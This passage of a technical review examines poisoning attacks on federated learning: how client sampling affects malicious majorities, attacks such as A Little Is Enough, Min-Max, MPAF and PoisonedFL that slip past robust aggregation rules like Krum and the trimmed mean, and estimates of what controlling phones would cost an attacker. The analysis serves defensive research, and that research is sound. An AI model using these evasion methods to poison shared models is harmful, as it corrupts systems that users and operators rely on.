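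Malicious clients are more likely to make up at least half of a round when the round's size varies unpredictably. Maric and Abbas study networks that include satellites, where connections are intermittent, and let each client take part independently with some probability. If that probability is 10 percent for each of the 100 clients in the example, the average round still has ten participants, but some rounds have only three or four. The chance that at least half of a round is malicious rises from 0.07 to 0.29 percent, and the chance of at least one such round in 1,000 rises from 49 to 94 percent.

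When malicious clients are a very small fraction of the population, the main uncertainty is whether any of them takes part in a given round. Suppose that 100 of a million phones are malicious, or 0.01 percent. If the server selects 50 phones per round, at least one malicious phone appears in about 0.5 percent of rounds. If it selects 5,000, at least one appears in about 39 percent. Plain averaging gives each update a weight of 1/50 in the smaller rounds and 1/5,000 in the larger ones. Over 1,000 rounds, the attacker can expect five malicious updates with the smaller rounds and 500 with the larger ones, but their total weight is the same.

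### How many clients must the server select?

Allouah and colleagues begin their 2024 paper on client sampling with a server that selects one client per round. Training can then succeed only if the server never picks a malicious client. If M of the N clients are malicious, the probability of this over T rounds is (1 − M/N)^T. With 10 percent malicious clients and 50 rounds, it is about half a percent.

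For larger rounds, let b be the number of malicious updates that the operator sets the aggregation rule to tolerate. The tolerated share, b/n, must lie between M/N and one half. Allouah and colleagues proved that m stays at or below b in all T rounds with probability at least p if the server selects every client or if

n ≥ ln(T/(1 − p)) / D(b/n, M/N).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For two shares α and β it is

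D(α, β) = α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β)).

D is zero when the two shares are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. If a fraction β of all clients is malicious, the chance that the malicious share of n randomly selected clients reaches a higher value α is at most e^(−nD). The chance that this happens in at least one of T rounds is at most T × e^(−nD). Requiring this bound to be at most 1 − p and solving for n gives the condition.

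The condition is awkward to use because b/n depends on n, so Allouah and colleagues also give a simpler threshold for n, above which a suitable b always exists. The threshold is ln(4T/(1 − p)) divided by D(1/2, M/N), rounded up, plus 2. For 150 clients, 15 of them malicious, 500 rounds and 99 percent confidence, the logarithm is 12.21 and the divergence is 0.511. The quotient is 23.9, which rounds up to 24, so the threshold is 26, the figure they report.

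This number is sufficient but not necessary. An exact hypergeometric calculation shows that selecting 15 clients per round is enough to keep malicious clients below half of those selected in all 500 rounds with 99 percent confidence. The formula still shows how the requirement grows.

| Population fraction | Threshold for 500 rounds at 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 |
| 10% | 26 |
| 20% | 57 |
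| 30% | 143 |
| 40% | 601 |

The size of the population matters only as an upper limit, since the server can't select more clients than exist. The number of rounds matters little, because the threshold grows with its logarithm. When 10 percent of the population is malicious, training for ten times as long adds only four or five clients to the threshold. Cross-device systems typically select at least 50 clients per round, so they easily meet the threshold at that fraction.

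Preventing a malicious majority still leaves κ higher than it would be with full participation. With 26 clients per round, Allouah and colleagues set their rule to tolerate 11 malicious ones, or 42 percent, although only 10 percent of the population was malicious. The lowest possible κ is m/(n − 2m), where m is here the number of malicious clients tolerated, so the best rule with this setting has a κ of 11/4, or 2.75. If all 150 clients took part and the rule tolerated 15, κ would be 0.125. With 26 clients, an exact calculation would allow the rule to tolerate nine instead of 11, which would lower κ from 2.75 to about 1.1.

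Selecting more clients lets the operator bring b/n closer to M/N. Allouah and colleagues give a second, higher threshold above which the error caused by malicious clients is of the best possible order, and adding clients reduces it by at most a constant factor. For 1,000 clients, 200 of them malicious, their formula gives a threshold of 186 clients per round, which agrees with their remark that sampling about 20 percent is enough. For the case with 15 malicious clients out of 150, the formula gives 369, more than the population, so it guarantees the best order only if every client takes part.

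They also looked for a threshold experimentally. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten characters over 500 rounds, with 30 malicious clients out of 150, using nearest neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean. They set b to half the number of selected clients, rounded down. Training failed when the server selected fewer than 30 clients per round.

Allouah and colleagues present this as support for their theorem that too small a sample leads to failure, but the support is loose. For these numbers, the theorem predicts failure only below about three clients per round, while the threshold that guarantees success is 57. An exact calculation gives about 30 clients for 99 percent confidence, which seems to match the experiment. But with 25 clients per round, the chance of any malicious majority in 500 rounds is below 4 percent, so majorities are unlikely to explain a failure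 just below 30. However, such a run would contain about five rounds in which at least 40 percent of the selected clients were malicious, and robust rules can fail at malicious shares well below one half when honest clients' data differ. The choice of b may also have contributed, since a trimmed mean set to tolerate half the updates discards nearly all of them.

### Surviving a round with a malicious majority

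Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, object that the method of Allouah and colleagues requires sample sizes too large for efficient communication and offers no protection if a malicious majority does occur. They propose that the server store the latest contribution from every client and, in each round, apply the robust rule to the selected clients' new contributions together with the stored ones of all the others. The malicious share of the rule's input is then always M/N, even if every selected client is malicious.

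Each stored contribution is a client's momentum, or smoothed gradient. Because it becomes outdated, the server shrinks it a little each round the client is absent. Otsuka and colleagues report that their method reached the best accuracy with 20 percent of clients malicious and 10 percent taking part per round, a setting in which existing methods failed. The method suits populations in which clients return often. At 10 percent participation, a client returns every ten rounds on average, but a phone that takes part only once leaves a contribution that the server can never refresh. The server must also store as many numbers for each client as the model has parameters.

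Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, limit the harm differently. Their method uses the differences between successive gradients and shortens any that exceed a set size, so a round of only malicious clients can move the model a limited distance at most. But Allouah and colleagues note that its analysis relies on occasional rounds in which all clients take part, and that the method's remaining error grows as these rounds become rarer. Otsuka and colleagues add that the method needs large batches of data or gradients computed on a client's entire dataset, which is inefficient for deep learning.

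Maric and Abbas suggest a simpler precaution: the server can postpone a round until enough clients have responded.

### When malicious clients take part more often

The calculations so far assume that the server is equally likely to select any client. An attacker may be able to change this, for example by keeping the malicious devices permanently available. If each malicious client takes part with probability a and each honest one with probability h, Maric and Abbas give the expected malicious share of the participants as

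Ma / (Ma + (N − M)h).

With ten malicious clients out of 100, a at 100 percent and h at 10 percent, the malicious share is 10/19, or 53 percent. Malicious clients are still 10 percent of the population, but they now form a majority in the average round.

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) tested how availability matters when malicious clients give false labels to one class of images. As these clients became more available, the model recognised fewer images of that class. Their presence mattered most in the late rounds of training. But greater availability can't raise the malicious share of a round above M/n. An attacker with 100 phones can't supply more than 2 percent of a round of 5,000, however often those phones are online.

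Some servers choose clients by their data or behaviour instead of at random. The survey *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) warns that malicious clients can exploit this by making themselves more likely to be chosen. For instance, if the server favours clients that send small updates, an attacker can train a backdoor in very small steps.

### Fixed participation

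Many experiments put malicious clients into rounds on a schedule instead of using random selection. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, list the settings of 15 papers on backdoor attacks. Eight use a fixed pool, in which a set share of the clients is malicious throughout. The other seven use a fixed frequency, in which one malicious client takes part every so many rounds, and in four of these it takes part in every round of the attack. Three of the eight fixed-pool papers don't use random selection either, because all clients participate in every round.

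A fixed schedule can make malicious clients participate far more often than random selection would, as in Neurotoxin, one of the listed attacks. In its experiment, the server selects ten of 1,000 clients per round, and one malicious client takes part in each of 250 rounds, so the per-round malicious fraction is 10 percent. If the attacker controls only that client, the population fraction is 0.1 percent, and random selection would pick the client about two or three times in 250 rounds. Under random selection, the attacker would need to control 100 clients to average one per round, and about 370 to have at least one in 99 percent of rounds.

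Scheduling when attackers participate adds little if random selection would produce the same average number of attackers per round. Sun and colleagues compared scheduled attackers with random selection for a backdoor attack on a population of 3,383 clients, 30 of them selected per round. To keep the averages equal, they paired one attacker in every round with a population that was 3.3 percent malicious, and one attacker in every tenth round with a population that was 0.33 percent malicious. The results were similar, with the scheduled attacks slightly stronger.

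When 3.3 percent of clients are malicious, random selection leaves about 36 percent of rounds with no attacker and about 26 percent with two or more. This uneven spread may explain the small difference. In this experiment, attackers selected for the same round split one malicious update between them, so a second attacker adds little, and rounds without attackers give honest clients a chance to undo the damage.

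Less frequent participation by attackers may only delay a backdoor. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) tested backdoors that target inputs rare in ordinary data. In one arrangement, attackers took part at a fixed frequency, which ranged from one round in 100 to every round. In the other, attackers made up between 0.5 and 5 percent of all clients, and each round's participants were selected at random. In both, the model learned the backdoor more slowly when attackers appeared less often, but it still learned it if training went on long enough.

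### Two estimates of the attacker's burden

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* criticises fixed participation with two calculations. In the first, a server selects ten of 100 clients per round, and an attacker must compromise at least 71 of the 100 to have a 99 percent chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round.

The exact number is 69. With 69 malicious clients, the chance that the server selects three or fewer is 0.91 percent, and with 68 it is 1.12 percent. The figure of 71 comes from the binomial formula, which treats the ten selections as independent, as if the server could pick the same client twice. This small difference does not change the criticism that an experiment that fixes four malicious clients in every round of ten gives the attacker more than control of 40 percent of the population would. But 99 percent certainty in each round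 is a strict requirement. With 40 malicious clients, the server selects four on average, and at least four in 63 percent of rounds. If an attack depends mainly on the average number of malicious clients selected per round, as the comparison by Sun and colleagues suggests for their backdoor, 40 is a fairer estimate of what the attacker needs.

The second calculation, in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, assumes that the server selects 10 percent of clients per round. The paper puts the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and calls such an attack almost impossible. But that is the chance that the server selects one particular client in all five rounds. An attacker who controls several clients doesn't need the same one to be selected each time. As Kairouz and colleagues noted in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated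 Learning*, one attacker with many colluding clients could participate continuously.

With ten malicious clients out of 100, the server selects at least one of them in 67 percent of rounds. The chance that it does so in all of five given rounds is 0.67⁵, or about 13 percent, more than 13,000 times the published figure. The attacker can also wait for five such rounds in a row. Over 1,000 rounds, an attacker with ten clients can expect more than forty separate runs of at least that length, while an attacker with a single client has less than a 1 percent chance of getting one.

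## How much does each extra power add to an attack?

When 20 percent of clients are malicious, the damage from published untargeted attacks ranges from none to reducing the model to random guessing. Attackers can do more harm if they see the honest updates, know the aggregation rule or communicate with one another. But how attackers use these powers often matters more than which ones they have. Few experiments vary only one power at a time.

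### Attacks that need little knowledge

The simplest attack is to send random numbers. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) tested this with fake clients on a model that learns to recognise handwritten digits. With plain averaging, the final model's error rate rose from 2.1 to 90 percent, no better than guessing among ten digits. With Multi-Krum, it rose only to 2.6 percent.

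In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) tested noise that is much harder to tell from honest updates. For each parameter, they fitted a normal distribution to the values of all 100 clients and drew the values of the 20 malicious clients from it. They tested this attack against Krum, the trimmed mean and the median on five combinations of model and dataset. In 14 of the 15 cases, the final error rate rose by at most 3 percentage points. This attacker sees every honest update but does almost no harm, because the noise pushes the model in no particular direction.

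Label flipping requires only the malicious clients' own data. Fang and colleagues reversed the order of the labels, as Yin and colleagues had done with digits. The error rate rose by 3 percentage points or less in 11 of the 15 cases. The largest increase was 20 points, on images of tumour tissue with the trimmed mean as the aggregation rule.

In sign flipping, each malicious client trains honestly, then reverses the sign of its update. If 20 percent of clients do this and the honest clients all agree, the average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the honest update. Training slows but still goes in the right direction. To stop training, the malicious clients would have to make their reversed updates four times as long, and robust rules are good at limiting the effect of unusually long updates.

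### Hiding among the honest updates

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), by contrast, keeps the malicious updates close to the honest ones. The malicious clients compute honest updates from their own data and pool them. For each parameter, they calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the pooled updates, and all of them send μ + zσ. They need genuine data and a way to communicate, but they do not need to see the other clients' updates if their own data are representative. They send the same updates whatever the aggregation rule.

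The size of the hidden shift, z, depends on how many clients are malicious. To set the median of 50 values, the attacker needs 26 clients at or beyond the malicious value. With 24 malicious clients, two honest ones must lie beyond it by chance. Two is about 8 percent of the 26 honest clients, and in a normal distribution 8 percent of values lie more than 1.43 standard deviations above the mean, so z is 1.43. In general, if s is the number of honest clients needed,

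s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m and Φ(z) = (n − m − s)/(n − m),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. The February 2019 preprint divides by n instead of n − m, which gives higher values of 1.75, 0.47 and 0.20 for the three cases in the table. But only the n − m honest clients can lie beyond the malicious value by chance, so the table uses their number.

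| Malicious clients out of 50 | Honest clients needed beyond the malicious value | Hidden shift z, and shift of the median | Resulting shift of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 of 26 | 1.43σ | 0.69σ |
| 10 | 16 of 40 | 0.25σ | 0.05σ |
| 5 | 21 of 45 | 0.08σ | 0.008σ |

Cutting the number of malicious clients from 24 to five makes the shift of the median 17 times smaller. The shift of the average becomes about 80 times smaller, because there are fewer malicious clients and each sends a smaller shift. Even if the five clients give up concealment and send enormous values, they move the median by only about 0.14σ.

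Baruch and colleagues measured how much harm shifts of different sizes do by applying each one to every client's update. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, a shift of 0.5σ lowered peak accuracy from 59.6 to 28.4 percent, and 1σ lowered it to 20.9 percent. They did not test shifts between zero and 0.5σ, so we can't tell from these figures what 0.25σ or 0.08σ would do.

Their attack experiments don't test the formula's small shifts either. With 12 malicious clients out of 51, the formula allows a shift of 0.36σ, but they used 1.5σ on handwritten digits. On CIFAR10, with about 20 percent malicious clients, the formula allows 0.28σ, but they used 1σ and kept it there when they cut the malicious share to 5 percent. The attack worked in these experiments, but with shifts about four times as large as the formula allows, or more.

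With 20 percent malicious clients on CIFAR10, accuracy fell by 66 percent for Krum, 45 percent for a variant of the trimmed mean and 28 percent for plain averaging. These must be relative losses, since accuracy was only 59.6 percent to begin with. They correspond to attack impacts of about 39, 27 and 17 points in peak accuracy. Averaging did best because a shift of 1σ by a fifth of the clients moves the average by only 0.2σ.

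Krum did worst because it copies a single update in full. If honest updates vary independently in each parameter, the squared distance between two of them is about 2σ² per parameter, because both deviate from the mean. The squared distance between a malicious update at μ + zσ and an honest one is about (1 + z²)σ², which is smaller when z is below 1. Krum therefore tends to select the malicious update even if only one client sends it, so the number of malicious clients limits the hidden shift much more under the median than under Krum.

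The attack also depends on heterogeneity, since σ is small when the honest updates nearly agree. The abstract of the conference version of *A Little Is Enough* explicitly states that the variance between the clients' updates must be high enough. The meta-review published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, asked for the threat model to be clarified in detail, because some of the defeated methods might still be robust in their original setting.

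### Aiming at a known aggregation rule

Fang and colleagues designed attacks for particular aggregation rules. In each round, the attacker works out whether honest training would raise or lower each parameter, then tries to push that parameter as far as possible in the opposite direction.

To attack the trimmed mean, malicious clients send values just outside the honest range. Suppose honest training would raise a parameter, and eight honest clients send the numbers from 1 to 8. Two malicious clients each send 0.9 to pull the average down. The server drops the two smallest values, both malicious, and the two largest, 7 and 8. The remaining values average 3.5, below the honest average of 4.5, even though the server discarded both malicious values.

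To attack Krum, one malicious client sends an update shifted against the direction of training, and the others send nearly identical updates so that the first has close neighbours. The attacker searches for the largest shift at which Krum still selects the first client's update.

An attacker with full knowledge sees the data and updates of all clients, while one with partial knowledge sees only those of the malicious clients, including the updates they would have sent if they were honest, and uses them to estimate the rest. Against the trimmed mean, an attacker with partial knowledge estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest values, then sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean, which will probably lie outside the honest range.

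Full knowledge helped the attacker much more in some cases than in others. For a simple digit classifier trained with the trimmed mean, the final error rate was 12 percent without an attack, 23 percent with a partial-knowledge attack and 52 percent with a full-knowledge attack. For the tissue images, also with the trimmed mean, both attacks raised the error rate from 17 to 69 percent. Across the 15 cases, full knowledge raised the error rate by a median of 4 percentage points over partial knowledge.

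The median gain from label flipping to the partial-knowledge attack was larger, at 13 points, but that step adds several powers at once. The attacker can choose updates directly, knows the aggregation rule and coordinates the malicious clients. The experiment does not measure how much each power contributes.

### Separating knowledge of the updates from knowledge of the rule

*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) varies two kinds of attacker knowledge separately. The malicious clients start from an estimate of the honest average and move away from it in a harmful direction. If the attacker knows the aggregation rule, it chooses the distance that does the most damage under that rule. If not, it keeps the malicious update about as close to the honest updates as the honest updates are to one another.

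The Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks use different definitions of closeness to the honest updates. In Min-Max, the malicious update's distance from any honest update may not exceed the largest distance between two honest updates. In Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates may not exceed the largest such sum for an honest update. An attacker who cannot see the honest updates uses updates computed from the malicious clients' genuine data instead.

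The table gives the attack impact, meaning the drop in peak accuracy, when 20 percent of clients are malicious. For attackers who do not know the aggregation rule, it shows the stronger of Min-Max and Min-Sum, although a real attacker would have to choose between them in advance. The 50 CIFAR10 clients hold similar data and all take part in every round. In FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, each client holds one person's writing, and the server selects 60 of 3,400 clients per round.

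| Dataset and rule | Knows updates and rule | Knows updates only | Knows rule only | Knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, Krum | 43.6 | 30.1 | 43.1 | 30.2 |
| CIFAR10, Multi-Krum | 36.8 | 30.8 | 35.3 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR10, trimmed mean | 45.8 | 41.6 | 45.0 | 38.7 |
| CIFAR10, median | 40.9 | 39.6 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| FEMNIST, Krum | 30.0 | 9.8 | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| FEMNIST, Multi-Krum | 78.8 | 79.5 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
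| FEMNIST, trimmed mean | 24.3 | 29.7 | 20.1 | 25.2 |
| FEMNIST, median | 30.2 | 26.7 | 18.2 | 19.8 |

For an attacker who knows any of these four rules, seeing the honest updates adds less than 2 points on CIFAR10 but between 4 and 27 points on FEMNIST. A likely reason is that handwriting differs between FEMNIST clients, so malicious clients can't predict the other clients' updates well from their own data. The two datasets also differ in how many clients take part per round, so the differences in handwriting may not explain the whole gap.

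Knowing the rule helps most against Krum, where it adds about 13 points on CIFAR10 and 20 on FEMNIST for an attacker who sees the honest updates. But in all four FEMNIST rows, an attacker who cannot see the honest updates does better without knowing the rule. An attacker could always ignore the extra knowledge and use Min-Max or Min-Sum, so these results show that the attack designed for the rule was not the best one available. Small differences may also be due to chance, because each figure is the average of three runs. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute one case in which Min-Max did 3.9 points better with less knowledge to randomness in training.

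The design of the attack made a larger difference than either kind of knowledge. On CIFAR10 with the trimmed mean, when the attacker knew both the updates and the rule, the attack by Fang and colleagues had an impact of 15.8 points, compared with 45.8 for the attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. The choice of direction alone can have a large effect. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR10, moving each parameter in proportion to its standard deviation had an impact of 36.8 points, compared with 14.2 for moving directly against the average honest update.

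Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also found that their attack on Krum reduced a CIFAR10 model to random guessing with only 5 percent of clients malicious. This is expected because Krum adopts a single update.

They then let the server select only ten of the 50 CIFAR10 clients per round. The average malicious share remained 20 percent, but the impact of an attacker who knew the updates and the rule fell from 45.8 to 14.0 points for the trimmed mean and from 43.6 to 34.0 for Krum. They explain that the attacker can no longer corrupt the model constantly. With ten malicious clients among the 50, about 35 percent of rounds include at most one of them. Participating in every round is therefore a considerable power in itself, though papers rarely list it as one.

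### Fake clients with no genuine data

The attacks described so far, apart from random noise, use genuine data or honest updates. MPAF, which Cao and Gong introduced in 2022, uses only fake clients and the shared model the server sends them. The attacker picks a model with poor accuracy, such as one with random parameters. In each round, the fake clients send the difference between this model and the current shared model, multiplied by a large number, to pull the shared model towards the inaccurate one.

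In the digit experiment by Xie and colleagues, MPAF raised the final error rate from 2.3 to 31 percent with norm bounding and from 2.1 to 11.3 percent with the trimmed mean. With Multi-Krum, the error rate stayed below 3 percent. Xie and colleagues attribute such weak results partly to inconsistency over time. From each round to the next, MPAF reversed the direction in which it pushed more than 35 percent of the parameters, so later updates undid some of the earlier damage. The attack by Fang and colleagues reversed about 10 percent of the directions per round during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, when it did considerable harm, but more than 40 percent later, when the model recovered.

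Their own attack, PoisonedFL, pushes the model in the same direction in every round. Before the attack starts, the attacker decides at random whether to raise or lower each parameter. A random direction works because moving a model far enough in one ruins it. A defence may shrink the malicious contribution in every round, but what remains adds up because the direction stays the same.

The attacker also has to choose how large to make the malicious updates. To estimate roughly how large honest updates are for each parameter, the attacker takes the change in the shared model since the previous round and subtracts the fake clients' estimated contribution. The attacker then checks whether the parameters have recently moved in the chosen direction. If only about half have, as would happen by chance, the server is probably filtering out the malicious updates, so the fake clients send smaller ones.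 This feedback partly makes up for not knowing the aggregation rule.

Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL and seven rival attacks against eight defences on five datasets. They added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones. Their figure of 20 percent is relative to the genuine clients, and the fake clients made up 16.7 percent of the total. The server selected 10 percent of clients per round. They gave five of the rival attacks access to all the honest updates. PoisonedFL caused a higher final error rate than every rival in 32 of the 40 cases. In six others, both it and at least one rival reduced the model to roughly random guessing or worse, and in the remaining two a rival did better.

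On the digits, PoisonedFL raised the error rate to 75 percent with Multi-Krum and to between 86 and 91 percent with the other seven defences. Its effect was smallest on a dataset of customer purchases with FLAME, a defence that discards outlying updates, where the error rate rose from 12 to 28 percent.

These results show that an attacker can do severe damage without genuine data or honest updates, but they do not isolate the effect of a constant direction, because PoisonedFL also adjusts the size of its updates in response to feedback. To get this feedback, the attacker must receive the shared model regularly. With 240 fake clients, the server selects about 24 in a typical round, so the attacker practically always receives the model. With 12 fake clients, or 1 percent of the number of genuine ones, the server would select none of them in about 28 percent of rounds. Adding fake clients therefore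 gives the attacker both more influence and more information, and the error rate on CIFAR10 rose as Xie and colleagues increased the share from 1 to 20 percent.

### Malicious clients that do not communicate

*XFED* assumes that compromised clients still have genuine data but don't communicate with each other. In its scenario, malware infects many devices and then acts on each one independently. Each compromised client computes its honest update and subtracts a multiple of it, as in sign flipping, but keeps the change small enough to look plausible. It estimates a suitable size from how far the shared model has typically moved between rounds.

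The main tests of *XFED* use 20 percent malicious clients and average accuracy over the last tenth of the training rounds. In the digit experiment with 100 clients, *XFED* had an impact of 15.2 points against the trimmed mean, compared with 13.6 for Min-Max and 21.3 for the attack by Fang and colleagues, whose malicious clients share their updates. Against FLAME, *XFED* had an impact of 79.2 points and Min-Max 34.1. FLTrust, in which the server compares updates with one computed from a small clean dataset, was the most effective defence and limited the impact of *XFED* to 7.4 points.

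The attacks differ in more than their powers, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of communication, even though they seem to show that it adds little or nothing. The table lists what each attack requires.

| Attack | Genuine data? | Honest clients' updates? | Aggregation rule? | Communication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Yes | No | No | No |
| *A Little Is Enough* | Yes | No | No | Yes |
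| Fang, partial knowledge | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fang, full knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Min-Max and Min-Sum, knowing neither updates nor rule | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| MPAF and PoisonedFL | No | No | No | One operator runs all clients |
| *XFED* | Yes | No | No | No |

By these criteria, *XFED* and the version of Min-Max it was compared with differ only in communication, but they also choose the direction and size of their updates differently. Such choices can outweigh any effect of communication. One version of *XFED* reverses the honest update while preserving the relative sizes of its parameters, and another changes every parameter by the same amount. Both require the same powers, but in the digit experiment with FLAME, the first had an impact of 79.2 points and the second 3.4. Isolating the effect of communication would require running one attack twice with the same number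 of malicious clients, once with pooled information and once without.

Even without communicating, the malicious clients push in similar directions, because they run the same program on the same shared model and, in most of these tests, their data come from the same distribution. With more varied data, their updates should agree less. *XFED* does report a smaller impact as heterogeneity increases, but attributes this to the model's lower accuracy without an attack. By contrast, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that the attacks they tested did more damage as heterogeneity increased.

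Each client in *XFED* must also have seen a sequence of shared models to estimate a plausible size for its update. A hospital that takes part in every round has seen such a sequence, unlike a phone that takes part only once.

### The same attack in two papers

The results for PoisonedFL show that the rest of the setting can greatly change an attack's effect even when the attacker's knowledge stays the same. In the digit experiment by Xie and colleagues, PoisonedFL lowered the final accuracy by 73 points with Multi-Krum and by 87 points with the trimmed mean. When *XFED* repeated the attack on digits, the impacts were 4.7 and 14 points. Both papers give the share of malicious clients as 20 percent.

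Xie and colleagues used 1,440 clients with varied data, selected a tenth of them per round and trained for about 2,500 rounds. *XFED* used 100 clients with similar data, all of which took part in each of 275 rounds. The shorter training may be especially important, because PoisonedFL relies on small effects that accumulate over time. The models and the exact measure of accuracy also differed.

In *XFED*'s cross-device test on customer purchases with 10,000 clients, PoisonedFL had much larger impacts, of 41 points against Multi-Krum and 62 against the trimmed mean, which were about the same as those of *XFED*'s own attack. *XFED* concludes that PoisonedFL performs well in cross-device settings but is highly sensitive to its parameters and does not carry over well to cross-silo settings. Even in the cross-device test, PoisonedFL had an impact of only about 4 points against FLAME and FLTrust.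 Xie and colleagues had reported about 16 points against FLAME and 46 against FLTrust, also on customer purchases.

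## How many clients could a real attacker control, and what damage would they do?

Attack papers typically give the attacker 20 percent of the clients, and leading ones have allowed 25 percent. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25 percent of them would control 250 million phones. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Google, consider at most 0.1 percent realistic for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning. They conclude from their experiments that attackers with such shares do little harm, even when the server uses plain averaging.

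The conclusion is well supported for servers that limit the length of updates, but much less so for servers that use plain averaging. It also depends on the server being able to keep fake clients out.

### What it costs to control a phone

An attacker who wants to send arbitrary updates has to break into each phone and keep control of it during training. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe three ways to get enough phones: buy them for about $25 each and remove their built-in restrictions, rent a large, undetected network of hijacked devices, or build such a network by compromising a popular app. The phones would then have to evade malware scanners and Android's checks for tampered devices. The attacker might also need a team of engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with the app and to work out what the server is training, which changes often.

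People with these skills could instead steal passwords, commit bank or advertising fraud, or demand ransoms. An insider at the company behind the app might more easily control at least 10% of clients, but would probably also control the server, which most threat models rule out. Data poisoning requires less access, so the researchers allow ten times as many malicious clients for it.

Both percentages are expert estimates, not counts of observed attacks. The researchers took them from two publications on production systems, which they had partly written, and from discussions at a 2020 Google workshop. They do not show how the costs lead to these percentages. The table applies their price of $25 per phone to populations of different sizes.

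| Clients, including the attacker's | 0.01% malicious | 0.1% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 phone, $25 | 10 phones, $250 | 2,000 phones, $50,000 |
| 1 million | 100 phones, $2,500 | 1,000 phones, $25,000 | 200,000 phones, $5 million |
| 1 billion | 100,000 phones, $2.5 million | 1 million phones, $25 million | 200 million phones, $5 billion |

These figures cover only the cost of buying the phones. They make 20 percent look absurd for Gboard, but not for an app with 10,000 users. An attacker with two phones would exceed the 0.01 percent limit there. Cost limits how many devices an attacker can control, and the same number of devices is a larger share of a smaller population. The researchers nevertheless apply the same percentages to every cross-device system, from a few thousand clients to ten billion. A small system may be less tempting to attack, but that is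 a separate argument about motive.

### Two threat models out of eight

Shejwalkar and colleagues classify untargeted attacks by three choices. The attacker poisons data or updates, sees the shared model or doesn't, and acts once before training or repeatedly during it. In all eight combinations, the attacker has genuine data only from the compromised clients.

The researchers reject six of the eight threat models. Two are contradictory because they let the attacker alter the updates on a device but not read the model there, and anyone who can do the first can do the second. In three others, the attacker sees the model but doesn't make full use of it, either poisoning only data or acting only once. An attacker must control many devices to see the model in most rounds, and with that much control could choose updates throughout training, which is a stronger attack. In the sixth, the attacker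 keeps adjusting the false data without seeing the model, and so has nothing to base the adjustments on.

Two threat models remain. In "nobox offline data poisoning", the attacker cannot see the shared model and plants false data once, before training. In "whitebox online model poisoning", the attacker sees the model whenever the server selects a compromised client, and chooses the update that client sends. The paper numbers these threat models differently in its table and its text, so the names are safer to use.

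The second threat model is hard to reconcile with a limit of 0.01 percent. If the server selects 50 clients per round, an attacker who controls 0.01 percent of clients sees the model in only about one round in 200. An attack such as PoisonedFL, which adjusts its updates based on how the model changes from round to round, could hardly work.

### The measured damage under plain averaging

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their two threat models on three datasets. For FEMNIST, they split each person's handwriting into ten parts to get 34,000 clients with about 20 images each. They divided the CIFAR10 photographs among 1,000 clients and a set of customer purchases among 5,000.

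Their data-poisoning attack gives examples false labels. They found that more false data produced larger and more harmful updates, so they pooled the compromised clients' data and added noise to it to make more examples. Each compromised client trained on 20,000 to 50,000 false examples, roughly 500 to 1,000 times the number of examples an honest client had. For model poisoning under plain averaging, the attacker multiplies an update that points in a harmful direction by a huge number, such as 10²⁰.

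The table shows the attack impact in peak accuracy, calculated from the figures in the paper's introduction.

| Dataset | Clients | Selected per round | Rounds | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 10.0 points | 2.0 points |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 3.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Purchases | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 9.0 points | 0.1 points |

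The results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 2 points for model poisoning and about 5 for data poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues' version for the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy contains the same conflict, so it does not settle which figures are right. In a later experiment in the paper, data poisoning had a negligible effect on FEMNIST with up to 1 percent malicious clients and about the same amount of false data per client, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 5 points.

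The conclusion depends on which figure is used. The researchers say untargeted attacks matter because a fall in accuracy from 85 percent to between 78 and 82 percent would be significant for a company with competitors. An attacker who controls one client in 10,000 causes losses of 9 or 10 points, which are serious by that standard.

It is also unclear how many malicious clients some of these experiments contained. With 1,000 clients, 0.01 percent is a tenth of a client, and with 5,000 it is half a client. The paper does not explain how the researchers simulated a fraction of a client. If they used one malicious client on CIFAR10, the true share was 0.1 percent, and the server would have selected that client about 25 times in 1,000 rounds. If they made each selected client malicious with a probability of one in 10,000, a run would have included only two or three malicious updates.

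### Why peak accuracy hides the worst case

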